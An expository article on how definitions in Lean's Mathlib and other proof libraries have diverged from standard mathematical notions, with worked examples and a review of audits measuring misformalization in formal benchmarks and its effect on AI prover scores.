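A Lean file refers to Mathlib's definitions by name. If a Mathlib upgrade replaces the definition behind a name or notation, a theorem that uses it can change meaning even though nobody edited the theorem.

The predicate `ContDiff`, which expresses how smooth a function is, has been mistaken for another notion. A real function is Cⁿ if its first n derivatives exist and are continuous, and C^∞ if it is Cⁿ for every n. It is analytic, or C^ω, if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Every analytic function is C^∞, but some C^∞ functions are not analytic.

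In `ContDiff ℝ n f`, the exponent n used to come from ℕ∞, the natural numbers with a top element ∞ added. In late 2024, Gouëzel's *Integrate analytic functions in the smooth hierarchy* changed the exponent's type to `WithTop ℕ∞`, which has another element, ω, above ∞, so that the same predicate could cover analytic functions. Differential geometry relies on second derivatives being symmetric, which holds for C² functions over the real or complex numbers but, over a general normed field (a field with an absolute value), only for analytic functions.

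Lean interprets the symbol `⊤` as the top element of whatever type it expects. Mathlib's documentation from before the change identifies the `⊤` of ℕ∞ with ∞. In the later documentation, Mathlib uses the new exponent type and requires a function to be analytic when n is ω. *RFC* (Eltschig, 2026), a proposal for new notation, confirms that ω is the `⊤` of the new type. The following theorem therefore has a different meaning in each version:

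```
theorem zero_everywhere (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f)
    (h : ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, f x = 0) :
    ∀ x, f x = 0
```

In the old version, the claim is that a C^∞ function that is zero on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero everywhere. This is false for the function that is 0 for x ≤ 1 and exp(−1/(x − 1)) for x > 1, whose derivatives all exist and equal 0 at x = 1. In the new version, the claim is about analytic functions and is true. Writing `(⊤ : ℕ∞)` would have avoided the change, because Lean converts that element to ∞ in the larger type. *Extend manifold smoothness* (Gouëzel, 2024) made the same change of exponent for functions between manifolds.

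The same refactor also changed the meaning of `AnalyticOn`, which used to require a function to be analytic on a neighbourhood of every point of a set. Gouëzel renamed that predicate `AnalyticOnNhd` and gave the name `AnalyticOn` to a weaker one, which depends only on the function's values on the set. A function that equals 0 on [0, 1] and 1 elsewhere satisfies the new `AnalyticOn` on [0, 1] but not the old one, because it jumps at both endpoints. A theorem with `AnalyticOn` in its conclusion could therefore become weaker without any change to its text.

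A proof that stops working after a library update can be a sign that a definition has changed, but not a reliable one. When Michael Stoll upgraded Mathlib in December 2024, one of his proofs about `ContDiff` broke. The error came from a lemma that had been generalized, and the meaning of `ContDiff` for his exponent, 2, had not changed. A benchmark statement that ends in `sorry` has no proof, so a change in its meaning cannot be noticed this way.

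*Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that updates to dependencies can change what a statement means. Each of its benchmark snapshots, such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`, fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib. The project also releases the same problems for newer versions and guarantees that the statements still compile. That guarantee would not rule out a change in meaning like the one to `zero_everywhere`, which is a valid statement in both versions.

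## Definitional errors found in shared formal libraries

Gouëzel extended a correct definition when he widened `ContDiff` to include analytic functions. Maintainers also change library definitions because they are wrong, and by the time they do, many theorems may depend on them.

A correction changes which objects satisfy a definition. A declared restriction leaves the definition unchanged and adds a note on where it is accurate. A redesign makes a definition easier to use without changing its meaning for the objects mathematicians care about. Most of the cases below come from Mathlib, but this doesn't show that Mathlib has more errors than other libraries, such as Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs or Rocq's Mathematical Components.

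### An axiom with no known source

A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, such as the natural numbers under addition. In an ordered monoid, the operation also has to respect an order. Until about 2021, Mathlib's definition had two axioms for this, where other texts have one:

```
a ≤ b → c + a ≤ c + b      -- standard axiom
a + b < a + c → b < c      -- extra axiom
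```

Morrison's *feat(algebra/ordered_monoid): correct definition* removed an extra axiom from Mathlib's definition of an ordered monoid. Whoever added the axiom gave no source, and Morrison could not find it elsewhere. Morrison dates it to "ancient times", which means at most about four years earlier, since Mathlib began in 2017. Yury Kudryashov had already pointed out on the forum that the definitions with and without the axiom are not equivalent.

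The subsets of {1, 2}, with union as the operation and inclusion as the order, satisfy the standard axiom but not the extra one. The standard axiom holds because if A ⊆ B, then C ∪ A ⊆ C ∪ B. The extra axiom fails when A and B are both {1} and C is {2}, because A ∪ B = {1} is strictly smaller than A ∪ C = {1, 2}, but B is not a subset of C.

Mathlib's definition of ordered monoids was too narrow. Its theorems about them were true but did not apply to subsets under union. When Morrison dropped the extra axiom, only four lemmas broke, and each needed that axiom as an explicit hypothesis. Nothing else in Mathlib used those lemmas.

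Morrison judged that the error had done no harm in practice, because all the interesting examples are cancellative. In a cancellative ordered monoid, a common term can be removed from both sides of an inequality, which implies the extra axiom. But subsets under union are a common example that isn't cancellative, so the remark is best read as describing what Mathlib's users had needed up to then.

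### Manifolds with cusps and fractal edges

A manifold is a space that looks, near each point, like a piece of some standard space. For a surface without an edge the standard space is the plane, and for a surface with an edge it is a half-plane. Mathlib calls the standard piece, together with its embedding in a vector space, a model with corners. Textbooks usually allow a short list of models, such as whole spaces, half-spaces and quadrants, but Mathlib allowed any piece that met a few technical conditions. Two are listed in its older documentation. The piece had to lie in the closure of its interior, and it had to have unique derivatives, meaning that a function's values on the piece determine its derivative at every point.

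Rothgang (2025), in *Fixing the definition of models with corners*, called Mathlib's definition of a model with corners "wrong, in the sense of being too general". Every complex manifold should also be a real manifold, because a complex number is a pair of real numbers. Under that definition this could fail, because a set on which complex derivatives are unique need not have unique real derivatives.

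An example is the region of the complex plane where x ≥ 0 and |y| ≤ x², which narrows to a cusp at 0. A complex derivative at 0 is multiplication by a single complex number, and the function's values along the real axis determine that number. A real derivative has separate parts for the x and y directions, and near 0 the region is too thin to determine the y part. The function y has absolute value at most x² on this region, so both the zero map and the map y are real derivatives of it at 0. The region was an acceptable model for complex manifolds but not for real ones.

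Floris van Doorn added that the Koch snowflake, a region with a fractal edge, seemed to count as a smooth manifold, because it could serve as its own model. Gouëzel at first disagreed, then accepted that it did count with such a strange model.

Van Doorn and Gouëzel also disagreed about how to choose a definition. Van Doorn objected to starting from the weakest conditions that suffice for the theorems proved so far and changing them whenever the next theorem needs more. He wanted to allow only the kinds of model that occur in the literature. Gouëzel thought a very specific definition would hide which properties matter and make proofs harder. He asked to see a theorem for which the change mattered.

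He later gave a reason himself, which Rothgang copied into the thread. In Riemannian geometry, the distance between two points is the greatest lower bound of the lengths of the paths between them. Suppose the model is a comb whose teeth have height 1, are joined only at the top, and get closer and closer to a last tooth at 0. The foot of one tooth may be 1/n from the foot of the last, but a path between them has to go up one tooth and down the other, so the distance along the comb is about 2. Points that are close in the manifold's topology would then be far apart in its metric.

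This blocked work on Riemannian manifolds, and by the end of June 2025 the participants had agreed on a fix. Mathlib's *C^n manifolds (possibly with boundary or corners)* now requires the model's image to be convex if the field is the real or complex numbers, and to be the whole vector space over any other field. The convexity condition rules out the cusp, the snowflake and the comb. Real derivatives are unique on a convex set with nonempty interior, so every complex model is now also a real model.

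The repaired definition still differs from the textbook one. It allows a solid square pyramid as a model because the pyramid is convex, but four faces meet at its tip, and at most three meet at any corner of a three-dimensional textbook manifold. The documentation notes this difference and explains that convexity is what is needed for calculus and that it covers the standard examples. Van Doorn also saw a small risk that the new condition excludes some complex manifolds with boundary, since their usual models need not be convex. *Issues with manifolds* (Kudryashov, 2021) had already pointed out that complex manifolds with corners did not fit Mathlib's design. Complex derivatives preserve angles, so corners with different angles need different models, but Mathlib uses one fixed model for the whole manifold.

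In September 2025 a forum user asked whether theorems proved about complex manifolds in Lean were now incorrect. Patrick Massot replied that the maintainers would not have let a nonsensical result into Mathlib. Because the old definition was too broad, theorems about all the manifolds it covered remain true of the proper ones. Only results that construct a model were at risk, because they must now prove that it is convex. One of these had to change because it built new models by composing an old one with any smooth, smoothly invertible map, which can make a convex set non-convex. It now accepts only linear maps.

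### Torsion-free modules

A module is like a vector space whose scalars come from a ring instead of a field. The Stacks project's *Torsion free modules* calls a module torsion-free if a nonzero scalar times a nonzero element is never 0. It uses this definition only over a domain, a commutative ring in which a product of nonzero elements is never 0. Mathlib's `NoZeroSMulDivisors R M` has the same condition, but for any R:

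```
r • m = 0 → r = 0 ∨ m = 0
```

Over ℤ/6, no module except the zero module satisfies this. The argument is a special case of the one in Mathlib's *NoZeroSMulDivisors*:

1. Suppose the condition holds for a module that has a nonzero element m.
2. In ℤ/6, 2 × 3 = 0, so 2 • (3 • m) = 0.
3. Since 2 is not 0 in ℤ/6, the condition implies 3 • m = 0.
4. Since 3 is not 0 either, the condition implies m = 0, which is a contradiction.

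A theorem that assumed `NoZeroSMulDivisors R M` for an arbitrary commutative ring `R` applied only when `R` was a domain or `M` was zero, so it was less general than it looked.

The replacement is `Module.IsTorsionFree`. According to Mathlib's *Torsion-free modules*, it requires only that multiplication by each regular scalar be injective on the module, where a scalar r is regular if multiplication by r is injective on the ring. The regular elements of ℤ/6 are 1 and 5. Both have inverses, so multiplication by either is injective on any module, and every module over ℤ/6 is torsion-free. Over a domain, the old and new conditions are equivalent.

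The old condition could also be too wide. Checking products equal to 0 is enough in a module with subtraction, because r • m = r • m' means the same as r • (m − m') = 0, but it is not enough without subtraction. One example consists of the pairs (n, e), where n is a positive integer and e is 0 or 1, together with a separate zero element. Pairs are added entry by entry, with the second entries added modulo 2. With natural numbers as scalars, no nonzero scalar times a nonzero element gives zero, so the old condition holds. But doubling (1, 0) and doubling (1, 1) both give (2, 0), so the structure is not torsion-free by the new definition. In general, therefore, neither condition implies the other.

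Mathlib's *Torsion-free monoids and groups* notes this second fault. It describes a related definition, `Monoid.IsTorsionFree`, as "mathematically incorrect for monoids which are not groups", and `NoZeroSMulDivisors` as incorrect for the same reason. The file's own definition requires the map x ↦ xⁿ (x ↦ n • x in additive notation) to be injective for every nonzero n.

That definition differs from common usage for noncommutative groups, where "torsion-free" normally means only that no element other than the identity has finite order. For example, the group generated by the plane movements a(x, y) = (x + 1, −y) and b(x, y) = (x + 1, 1 − y) has no element of finite order besides the identity. But a² and b² both send (x, y) to (x + 2, y), so squaring is not injective. The group is therefore torsion-free in the usual sense but not in Mathlib's.

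The change to modules took about a year. In *Torsion-free modules?*, Pan (2025) noted in April 2025 that Mathlib had no definition called "torsion-free module". Andrew Yang replied that people could use `NoZeroSMulDivisors` over domains. Yaël Dillies had already proposed a special case and hoped to add the general notion later. At least one lemma about `NoZeroSMulDivisors` was deprecated in October 2025. By May 2026, Mathlib's documentation marked `NoZeroSMulDivisors` itself as deprecated and described `Module.IsTorsionFree` as the mathematically correct generalization.

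It is debatable whether `NoZeroSMulDivisors` was ever a wrong definition, since its name describes the condition accurately. The documentation was wrong to present the condition as a version of "torsion-free" that works for rings with zero divisors.

### Two mistakes in Agda's standard library

The standard library of Agda, another proof assistant, once had a definition of "prime" that included 1. In *Algebra.Definitions.RawSemiring*, an element p was prime if it was not 0 and if, whenever p divided a product xy, it divided x or y. The number 1 satisfies both conditions because it divides everything. The definition of `Irreducible` just above it also required that p not divide 1, which excludes units. A changelog of the library, included in *PLFA agda exercises*, lists the correction, which adds the same condition to `Prime`.

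The old definition counted 1 as a prime, so the theorem that every prime integer is irreducible was false. Any theorem that prime factorizations are unique was also false, since adding factors of 1 would give a different factorization.

The other mistake concerned `Conat`, the natural numbers with infinity added. The minimum of two positive numbers can be computed recursively as 1 plus the minimum of their predecessors. According to the notes for version 1.3, also in *PLFA agda exercises*, the library's function used the maximum in the recursive call. For 2 and 5 this gives 1 + max(1, 4), which is 5 instead of 2. The function would have been right whenever one of the numbers was 0 or both were equal, but a single test with two different positive numbers would have exposed the mistake.

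The changelog that lists the correction to `Prime` also lists the removal of the axiom x · 0 = 0 from the definition of a ring. Unlike Morrison's similar change to ordered monoids, this one corrects no error. The other ring axioms already imply x · 0 = 0, so the same objects are rings before and after. Since 0 = 0 + 0, the product x · 0 equals x · 0 + x · 0, and subtracting x · 0 from both sides gives x · 0 = 0.

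### Elliptic curves without a global equation

Every elliptic curve over a field has an equation of the form

```
y² + a₁xy + a₃y = x³ + a₂x² + a₄x + a₆
```

with coefficients in that field. Mathlib uses this equation as its definition over every commutative ring R, and requires the discriminant, a certain polynomial in the coefficients, to be a unit so that the curve is nonsingular. Algebraic geometers define an elliptic curve over R without an equation, as a family of curves that satisfies several geometric conditions. Such a family has a cubic equation near each point of the space attached to R, but for some rings these local equations do not combine into one equation over the whole of R.

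The obstruction comes from the Picard group of R, which classifies the modules that look like R locally but may differ from it globally. If the group is trivial, every elliptic curve over R has a global equation. Mathlib's *Weierstrass equations of elliptic curves* notes that the group is trivial for all fields and all principal ideal domains, such as ℤ, and calls the definition "mathematically accurate in many cases but also good for computation". The implementation notes give a slightly weaker sufficient condition, that the identity is the only element of the Picard group whose 12th power is the identity. For other rings, a theorem about all of Mathlib's elliptic curves may leave out some that a geometer would include.

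Mathlib's file already included this restriction when the group law, which adds two points on a curve, was still on its to-do list with the remark that associativity would be hard to prove. Mathlib later developed the group law for curves over a field, where the definition is accurate. The proof maps the points into a known commutative group, the ideal class group of the curve's coordinate ring, by an injective map that preserves addition. Associativity in that group then implies associativity on the curve.

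According to SageMath's *Elliptic curves over a general ring*, the computer algebra system requires only that an elliptic curve's discriminant be nonzero, although the usual definition requires it to be a unit. The curve y² = x³ − x has discriminant 64, which is nonzero but has no inverse in ℤ, so Sage accepts it as an elliptic curve over ℤ and Mathlib does not. Both systems document their choice, but anyone who translates a Sage computation into a Lean theorem has to notice the difference.

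Documentation can also settle a dispute over a name. Mathlib's *Semisimple Lie algebras* has separate predicates `HasTrivialRadical` and `IsSemisimple`, which are equivalent in characteristic zero but not in general, and notes that at least one textbook uses "semisimple" for the first. An older version of the file counted the zero module as irreducible, and the newer definition corrects this by excluding it. Otherwise, the number of irreducible pieces in a decomposition would not be well defined, because anyone could add more zero modules.

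### Redesign for convenience

Most of the revisions that Gusakov, Nelson and Watt survey changed definitions that were mathematically correct but awkward in Lean's type system.

The continuous functional calculus applies a continuous function f to an element a of an algebra, such as a matrix. Anatole Dedecker and Jireh Loreaux's first version, which the survey calls mathematically correct, accepted only functions whose domain was exactly the spectrum of a (for a matrix, its set of eigenvalues). A function defined on all complex numbers has a different type, so users had to restrict it to the spectrum and prove continuity each time. Even the rule that applying g∘f to a gives the same result as applying f and then g was awkward to state, because a and f(a) usually have different spectra.

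The later version, `cfc`, accepts any function from ℂ to ℂ. If the function is continuous on the spectrum of a and a is normal (it commutes with its adjoint), the result is the same as before. Otherwise the result is the junk value 0. If someone states a theorem with `cfc` and forgets the continuity hypothesis, Lean now accepts the formula, whereas the earlier version required a proof of continuity.

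Mathlib defines a matroid, which generalizes linear independence in vector spaces, on a ground set inside a larger Lean type. Mathematicians often delete an element from a matroid, and the larger type stays the same when they do. If the elements made up the whole type, each deletion would produce a matroid over a new type, and users would have to convert between the types. The structure also records both the bases and the independent sets, although each determines the other, and includes an axiom that a set is independent exactly when some base contains it. This redundancy doesn't change what a matroid is, because the axioms for bases and the axioms for independent sets can each be derived from the other.

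Graphs had the same difficulty with deleted vertices, but there Mathlib added a second definition. `SimpleGraph`, which dates from around 2020, uses a whole type of vertices and allows at most one edge between two of them. `Graph`, which was in Mathlib by May 2025, puts the vertices and edges in sets inside larger types and allows parallel edges. A theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other, so an author who writes "graph" has to choose which definition to use.

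Baanen's talk also covers why formal definitions differ from those on paper and how to design them to make proofs go smoothly. When Gusakov (2025), in *Refining definitions for formalization*, asked Lean users for examples of ugly workarounds, Massot hoped that these were extremely rare. In his experience, Lean forces people to clean up their definitions, which end up nicer than the ones on paper. In a small example of this from the survey itself, one of the two informal definitions of a matroid requires a finite set, even though the definitions were chosen to allow infinite matroids. The Lean structure has no such condition.

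A definition that is easy to use may not be equivalent to the one it replaces. As with `cfc`, the two can agree only on the inputs people had in mind. A proof that they are equivalent on a stated domain is better evidence than ease of use that a redesign has kept the meaning.

### What brings an error to light

These errors often come to light when someone can't prove a lemma that ought to be easy. The faulty notion of a manifold with corners came under discussion because a complex manifold could not be shown to be a real one. Such a failure is a reason to check the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Rothgang (2024), in *Boundary of [x,y], as a real manifold*, wanted to prove that the boundary of a closed interval consists of its two endpoints, thought that this was false in Mathlib, and proposed changing the half-space model. He probably misread the definition.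 He argued that points on the edge of a half-space are interior points of it, which is true in the half-space by itself, but a model maps the half-space into the full vector space, where they are not interior points.

Errors also appear when people apply a definition to new objects. "Torsion-free" needed a new definition once contributors wanted it to cover monoids and arbitrary rings. Yin (2023), in *Boundaryless manifold and interior point*, wanted Lean to infer automatically that Lie groups, which are groups that are also manifolds, have no boundary. Mathlib's `Boundaryless` required the model to fill the whole vector space, so a Lie group modelled on a half-space fails the requirement even if it has no boundary points. By August 2024 Mathlib also had `BoundarylessManifold`, which requires only that every point be an interior point.

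Comparing a definition with another source can reveal errors that no proof would. Morrison looked for the extra axiom in other texts and found it in none of them. The other source can also be a second formalization. This kind of comparison is not credited with finding any of the errors above, but it can at least give some reassurance. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt report that the designers of Mathlib's `Graph` independently arrived at a definition resembling one from the HOL proof assistant.

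### How far heavy use protects a definition

A common argument for trusting a library is that thousands of proofs depend on its definitions, so a mistake would have caused trouble by now. The cases above give this some support. Removing the extra axiom broke only four lemmas in the whole of Mathlib, and the group law for elliptic curves was never in doubt. But they also show where the errors survived:

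| Definition | Where it was mostly used | Where it differed from the usual notion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered monoid | Cancellative examples | Subsets under union |
| Model with corners | Whole spaces, half-spaces, quadrants | Regions with cusps or fractal edges |
| `NoZeroSMulDivisors` | Modules over domains | Modules over ℤ/6 |
| Elliptic curve | Curves over fields | Rings with a nontrivial Picard group |

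In each row, the definition was accurate for the objects that most users needed. Proving more theorems about those objects would have added little evidence about whether the definition was accurate for other objects.

Whether people notice an error in a definition depends on how they use the definition as well as how much. If a definition of ordered monoids is too narrow because it has an extra axiom, people who prove theorems about all ordered monoids won't notice, since an extra assumption can only make those proofs easier. Someone who tries to show that subsets under union form an ordered monoid will find the error immediately, because that requires a proof of every axiom. If a definition is too wide, examples are easier to construct than they should be, and people notice the error only when they can't prove an expected theorem about all of them. A definition is therefore well tested only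 if people have both built varied examples of it and proved the characteristic theorems about it.

Even in a large library, some parts may get little use. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically. That is about two theorems per definition on average. Basic notions such as groups and continuous functions certainly have far more, which leaves others with very few.

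Heavy use also makes a known error harder to repair. Contributors can fix a definition in a benchmark file by editing one line, but the change to models with corners took two months of discussion and required reworking other parts of the library. Until an error is fixed, a new theorem may concern the objects that earlier users avoided. The hundreds of correct uses of `NoZeroSMulDivisors` over ℤ or a field would not have made the definition right for a theorem about modules over ℤ/6.

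## How often definitions are found to be wrong

The errors in the previous sections were found one at a time, so they don't show how common such errors are. Several research groups have counted the errors in whole collections of formal statements. Most of their figures are rates of misformalization, and it is unknown how much of that is due to divergent definitions.

### Warnings from static checkers

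Ammanamanchi and colleagues presented the largest audit at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It covers five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F (488 problems), ProofNet (371), FormalMath (5,560), CombiBench (100) and ProverBench (325). Others have copied, corrected and repackaged some of these, so the audit includes 13 variants with 10,318 statements in total. Its programs produced 4,833 findings, and the audit classes 398 of them as mechanically proven defects.

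The programs are static checkers, which search a statement for known hazards. When a checker finds a division a / b, for example, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is not 0, and reports a finding if it can't. A hypothesis 0 < b is enough for the proof to succeed. Other checkers look for subtraction of natural numbers that may be cut off at 0, square roots of numbers that may be negative, contradictory hypotheses, and small counterexamples, such as integers between −10 and 10.

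The 4,833 findings can't be converted into an error rate, because one statement can trigger several checkers and the variants overlap. Two of the seven miniF2F variants contain the same formalizations packaged differently, and each contributes 74 findings. A finding also may not be a fault, since the checkers fail to recognize many valid guards and some theorems are true even when a divisor is 0. In one repository of miniF2F statements, the number of findings rose from 79 to 135 between an early version and a later one, while the number of proven defects fell from 13 to 6. The audit also gives two sets of counts for ProverBench, with 7 warnings about natural subtraction in one and 89 in the other.

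The 398 proven defects are better evidence, but half of them are axioms in ProverBench files. An axiom in a benchmark file is a defect even if it is true, because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything. The audit's own example, that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, is true because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. Another 79 of the findings are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false but not whether the cause is a definition, a missing hypothesis or a mistyped number.

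Static checkers miss most divergent definitions because nothing in a Lean file records which notion the author meant. For example, the covering-system file that omits the condition 1 < d contains no division or natural-number subtraction, and its theorem is true, so a search for counterexamples finds nothing. A checker can expose a wrong definition only if the mistake produces one of the listed hazards, a contradiction the checker can derive, or a counterexample small enough to find.

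### What counts as a definition mismatch

Ammanamanchi and colleagues have a category called "domain and definition". A domain mismatch is a wrong type, such as natural numbers where the problem is about integers. A definition mismatch occurs when the Lean objects do not represent the intended notion. For example, one calculus exercise asks for an indefinite integral, and its answer ends in "+ C". The Lean version uses Mathlib's integral sign, which stands for a definite integral over the whole real line whose value is a number, so C becomes an unexplained variable.

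This category includes some errors that are not divergent definitions and leaves out some that are. It includes wrong operators and wrong constants, which are mistakes in a theorem rather than in a definition. It also includes handwritten definitions of concepts that Mathlib already defines, such as the older ProofNet encoding of perfect sets, which the audit calls interchangeable with Mathlib's on paper. A definition that lacks a condition may instead count as a specification error, because the audit's instructions assign missing assumptions to that category. The period that could be 0 appears as a formalization error, and the file with the faulty `red_points` appears under missing specifications.

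The line between definition mismatch and domain mismatch is also unclear. One benchmark problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. In the Lean version, both divisions are between natural numbers and round down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the smallest n is 9. The audit labels this a definition mismatch, but it uses "domain mismatch" for the same kind of mistake in subtraction, where natural-number results are cut off at 0.

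### Language models as detectors

Static checkers cannot compare a statement with its source, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models can. They collected 92 problems whose faults were already known from community reports, corrections to CombiBench, and a comparison of ProofNet with its corrected version, ProofNet#. For each problem, they gave a model the original text, the Lean statement, a description of one type of error and three worked examples, and asked whether that error was present. They repeated this for six types of error, so they asked each model 552 questions.

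The models found most of the errors but also raised many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning caught 87% of the errors (its recall), but only 30% of its alarms were correct (its precision). GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a recall of 91% and a precision of 24%. They answered 68% and 55% of all questions correctly, respectively. If these figures are pooled over all 552 questions, they imply that the right answer was "yes" for only 80 to 85 of them. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have been about 85% accurate without finding any errors.

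The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into a single number, 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect detector. With reasoning switched on, all three models scored highest on definition mismatch:

| Type of error | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition mismatch | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Specification error | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Quantifier or indexing mismatch | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
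| Domain mismatch | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Error in the original problem | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Formalization error | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The paper's explanation is that definition mismatches are often explicit in the text. A reader who knows Mathlib can see that `IsField` is not the same as "division ring" without working out what the rest of the theorem implies. That is plausible, but the F1 score also depends on how common an error is in the test set. A model that catches 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound statements would have an F1 score of 0.78 if 30 of the 92 problems contained the error, but 0.33 if only 5 did. The paper does not give the number of problems with each type of error, so differences in frequency may explain part of the ranking.

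Even with the best-scoring model, Sonnet, people would still have a lot to check. If its recall for definition mismatch was the same as its overall recall, its F1 score of 0.57 corresponds to a precision of about 0.42, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test also doesn't measure how common definition mismatches are, because the researchers chose problems that were known to have faults.

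### Corrections in Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection, and sorts them by how the mistake arose:

| Category | Fixed | How the mistake arose |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | The translation changed the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. |
| Semantic | 103 | The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operator. |
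| Implicit conventions | 23 | The source left a condition unstated. |
| Reporting | 15 | The statement changed as people repeated it in the literature. |
| Syntactic | 9 | Lean read the text differently from what the formalizer expected, often because of brackets. |
| Mathematical | 1 | The source contained a genuine mathematical mistake. |

The three faulty definitions from this project discussed in earlier sections (polynomial growth, odd coefficients and the `Partition` of a group) are all in the semantic category. That category's total of 103 is not a count of faulty definitions, because it also includes theorems in which natural subtraction was cut off at 0 or a variable could be 0, and fixing those may not involve any definition.

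Wrong concepts also appear in other categories. The online catalogue entry for Erdős problem 128 used the term "subgraph", while Erdős's paper used "induced subgraph", which is a subgraph that keeps every edge between its vertices. The problem is trivial for ordinary subgraphs. A formalizer who followed the catalogue would have used the wrong concept, as happened with `IsField` in the FATE-X problem, but the project lists this case under implicit conventions. It adds that the case might also count as a reporting error and that the same statement had a quantifier mistake.

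The fixes amount to about 4% of the collection's present size, but this is not an error rate, because it leaves out the mistakes that nobody has found. Also, at least one of the project's examples comes from an internal draft, and more than a third of the statements are short tests and basic facts about definitions, which are easier to get right than research conjectures.

### A random sample of 100 statements

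The same project offers something closer to a rate. Its maintainers had drawn 100 statements at random from those that are not open problems, and frozen them so that people could compare AI provers on a fixed set. After the release, they went through all 100, using later corrections in the repository, manual checks and checks with language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements:

- 7 had a minor shift in meaning and were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones.
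- 4 could not be proved as stated.
- 3 were weaker than intended.

*Formal Conjectures* calls 14% a lower bound, because the checks may have missed some errors. The small sample also adds uncertainty of about 7 percentage points in either direction. Of the 100 statements, 50 are solved research problems, 7 are textbook results, and 43 are tests and basic facts. The paper does not report which of these groups the 14 faulty statements belong to. If all 14 were research problems or textbook results, the rate for those 57 statements would be about 25%.

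The sample excludes open conjectures, for which a faithful formalization matters most because nobody has a proof to compare it with. The audit also does not report whether each fault was in a definition or in the theorem itself. It sorts the faults by three effects on the problem, and a faulty definition can cause any of them. For example, the first version of `HasPolynomialGrowth` made one direction of Gromov's theorem unprovable and the other much weaker.

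### The effect on prover scores

A faulty statement lowers a prover's score if it is unprovable and can raise it if it is weakened. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the drop in score on 20 problems from four benchmarks, all unprovable because of a proven defect. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the original versions, but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones, respectively. The experiment was small, used small models, and included only problems chosen for their faults, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it is for a whole benchmark.

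For the second effect, the researchers ran provers on ProofNet and on ProofNet#, in which people had strengthened statements that were too weak. Pass rates were lower on ProofNet#, though the paper does not give the size of the drop. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the individual problems are sound.

In the frozen set of 100 statements, 4 are unprovable, which limits any prover to 96%, and 3 are weakened, which could add at most 3 points to a score. *Formal Conjectures* concludes that the effect on its results is minimal. That is fair for the large differences, such as the one between Claude Opus 5 without tools (38.6%) and with them (68%). It is less certain for the gap between Opus 5 with tools and AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's agent, which solved 66%. That gap is two problems, and the audit found two statements that might have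 a trivial shortcut. However, every system was tested on the same faulty statements, so the ranking would change only if one system used a shortcut that another missed.

### A numerical analysis textbook in Lean

Benchmarks mostly use notions that Mathlib already has. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) chose a subject that Mathlib barely covers, so that their AI system would have to build the theory itself. The system, based on Claude Opus 4.6, formalized 96 of the 175 statements in John Butcher's textbook *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, 84 of them with complete proofs. The researchers audited the result, which they call OpenMath, along with two formalizations by other AI systems, M2F and RepoProver.

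A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each Lean statement with the textbook's and judged whether each implied the other. If it judged that both implied each other, the Lean statement counted as faithful. If only the Lean statement implied the textbook's, it counted as stronger, which the researchers accept. If the Lean statement did not imply the textbook's, it normally counted as different. In a second test, a model that had not seen the textbook translated the Lean code back into English, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared that translation with the book.

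| Project | Subject | Statements judged directly | Different (direct) | Different (back-translation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | Analysis | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| RepoProver | Algebraic combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

OpenMath contains no `sorry` and no added axioms, so it has no defects by the usual measures. The two methods give similar totals for it but agree on only 69 of the 95 statements (72.6%). This means that only 26 of the roughly 40 statements each method marked as different were marked by both.

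Two of the researchers also graded 20 of the OpenMath statements. They agreed with all ten of the direct judge's favourable verdicts and with eight of its ten unfavourable ones. If they agreed with the same share of all 40 unfavourable verdicts, the rate would fall from 42% to about 34%.

Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath has the highest rate because Mathlib covers so little of its subject. That would fit the idea that mistakes are more common where authors have to write their own definitions, but the comparison is weak evidence because the three projects used different AI systems and different books. Also, the "textbook" text for M2F was nearly always a comment that M2F had written, so the judge mostly compared M2F's code with M2F's own description of it.

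### How the audit treats definitions

Some of the OpenMath statements are definitions. Definition 312A in Butcher's book uses four linked equations to define the elementary weights, internal weights and derivative weights for Runge–Kutta methods, which solve differential equations step by step. The Lean declaration defines only the derivative weights. Definition 356B explains when a method is reducible and how to construct the reduced method, but the Lean version contains only the first part.

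The judge and the researchers classified both as different from the textbook. Leaving out part of a theorem's claim is a serious fault, because the proof then covers less than the name suggests, but an incomplete definition is often harmless and need not be divergent. If the Lean version of the derivative weights is right, theorems about them have their intended meaning, and anyone who needs the elementary weights will notice that they are missing.

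The two questions about implication can also let wrong definitions pass. Implication holds between claims, so for a definition a judge has to ask whether having the Lean property implies having the textbook's. By that test, a definition that is too narrow, like the first version of `HasPolynomialGrowth`, counts as "stronger" and passes. The instructions also require the two statements to be similar in meaning, which might catch some of these cases.

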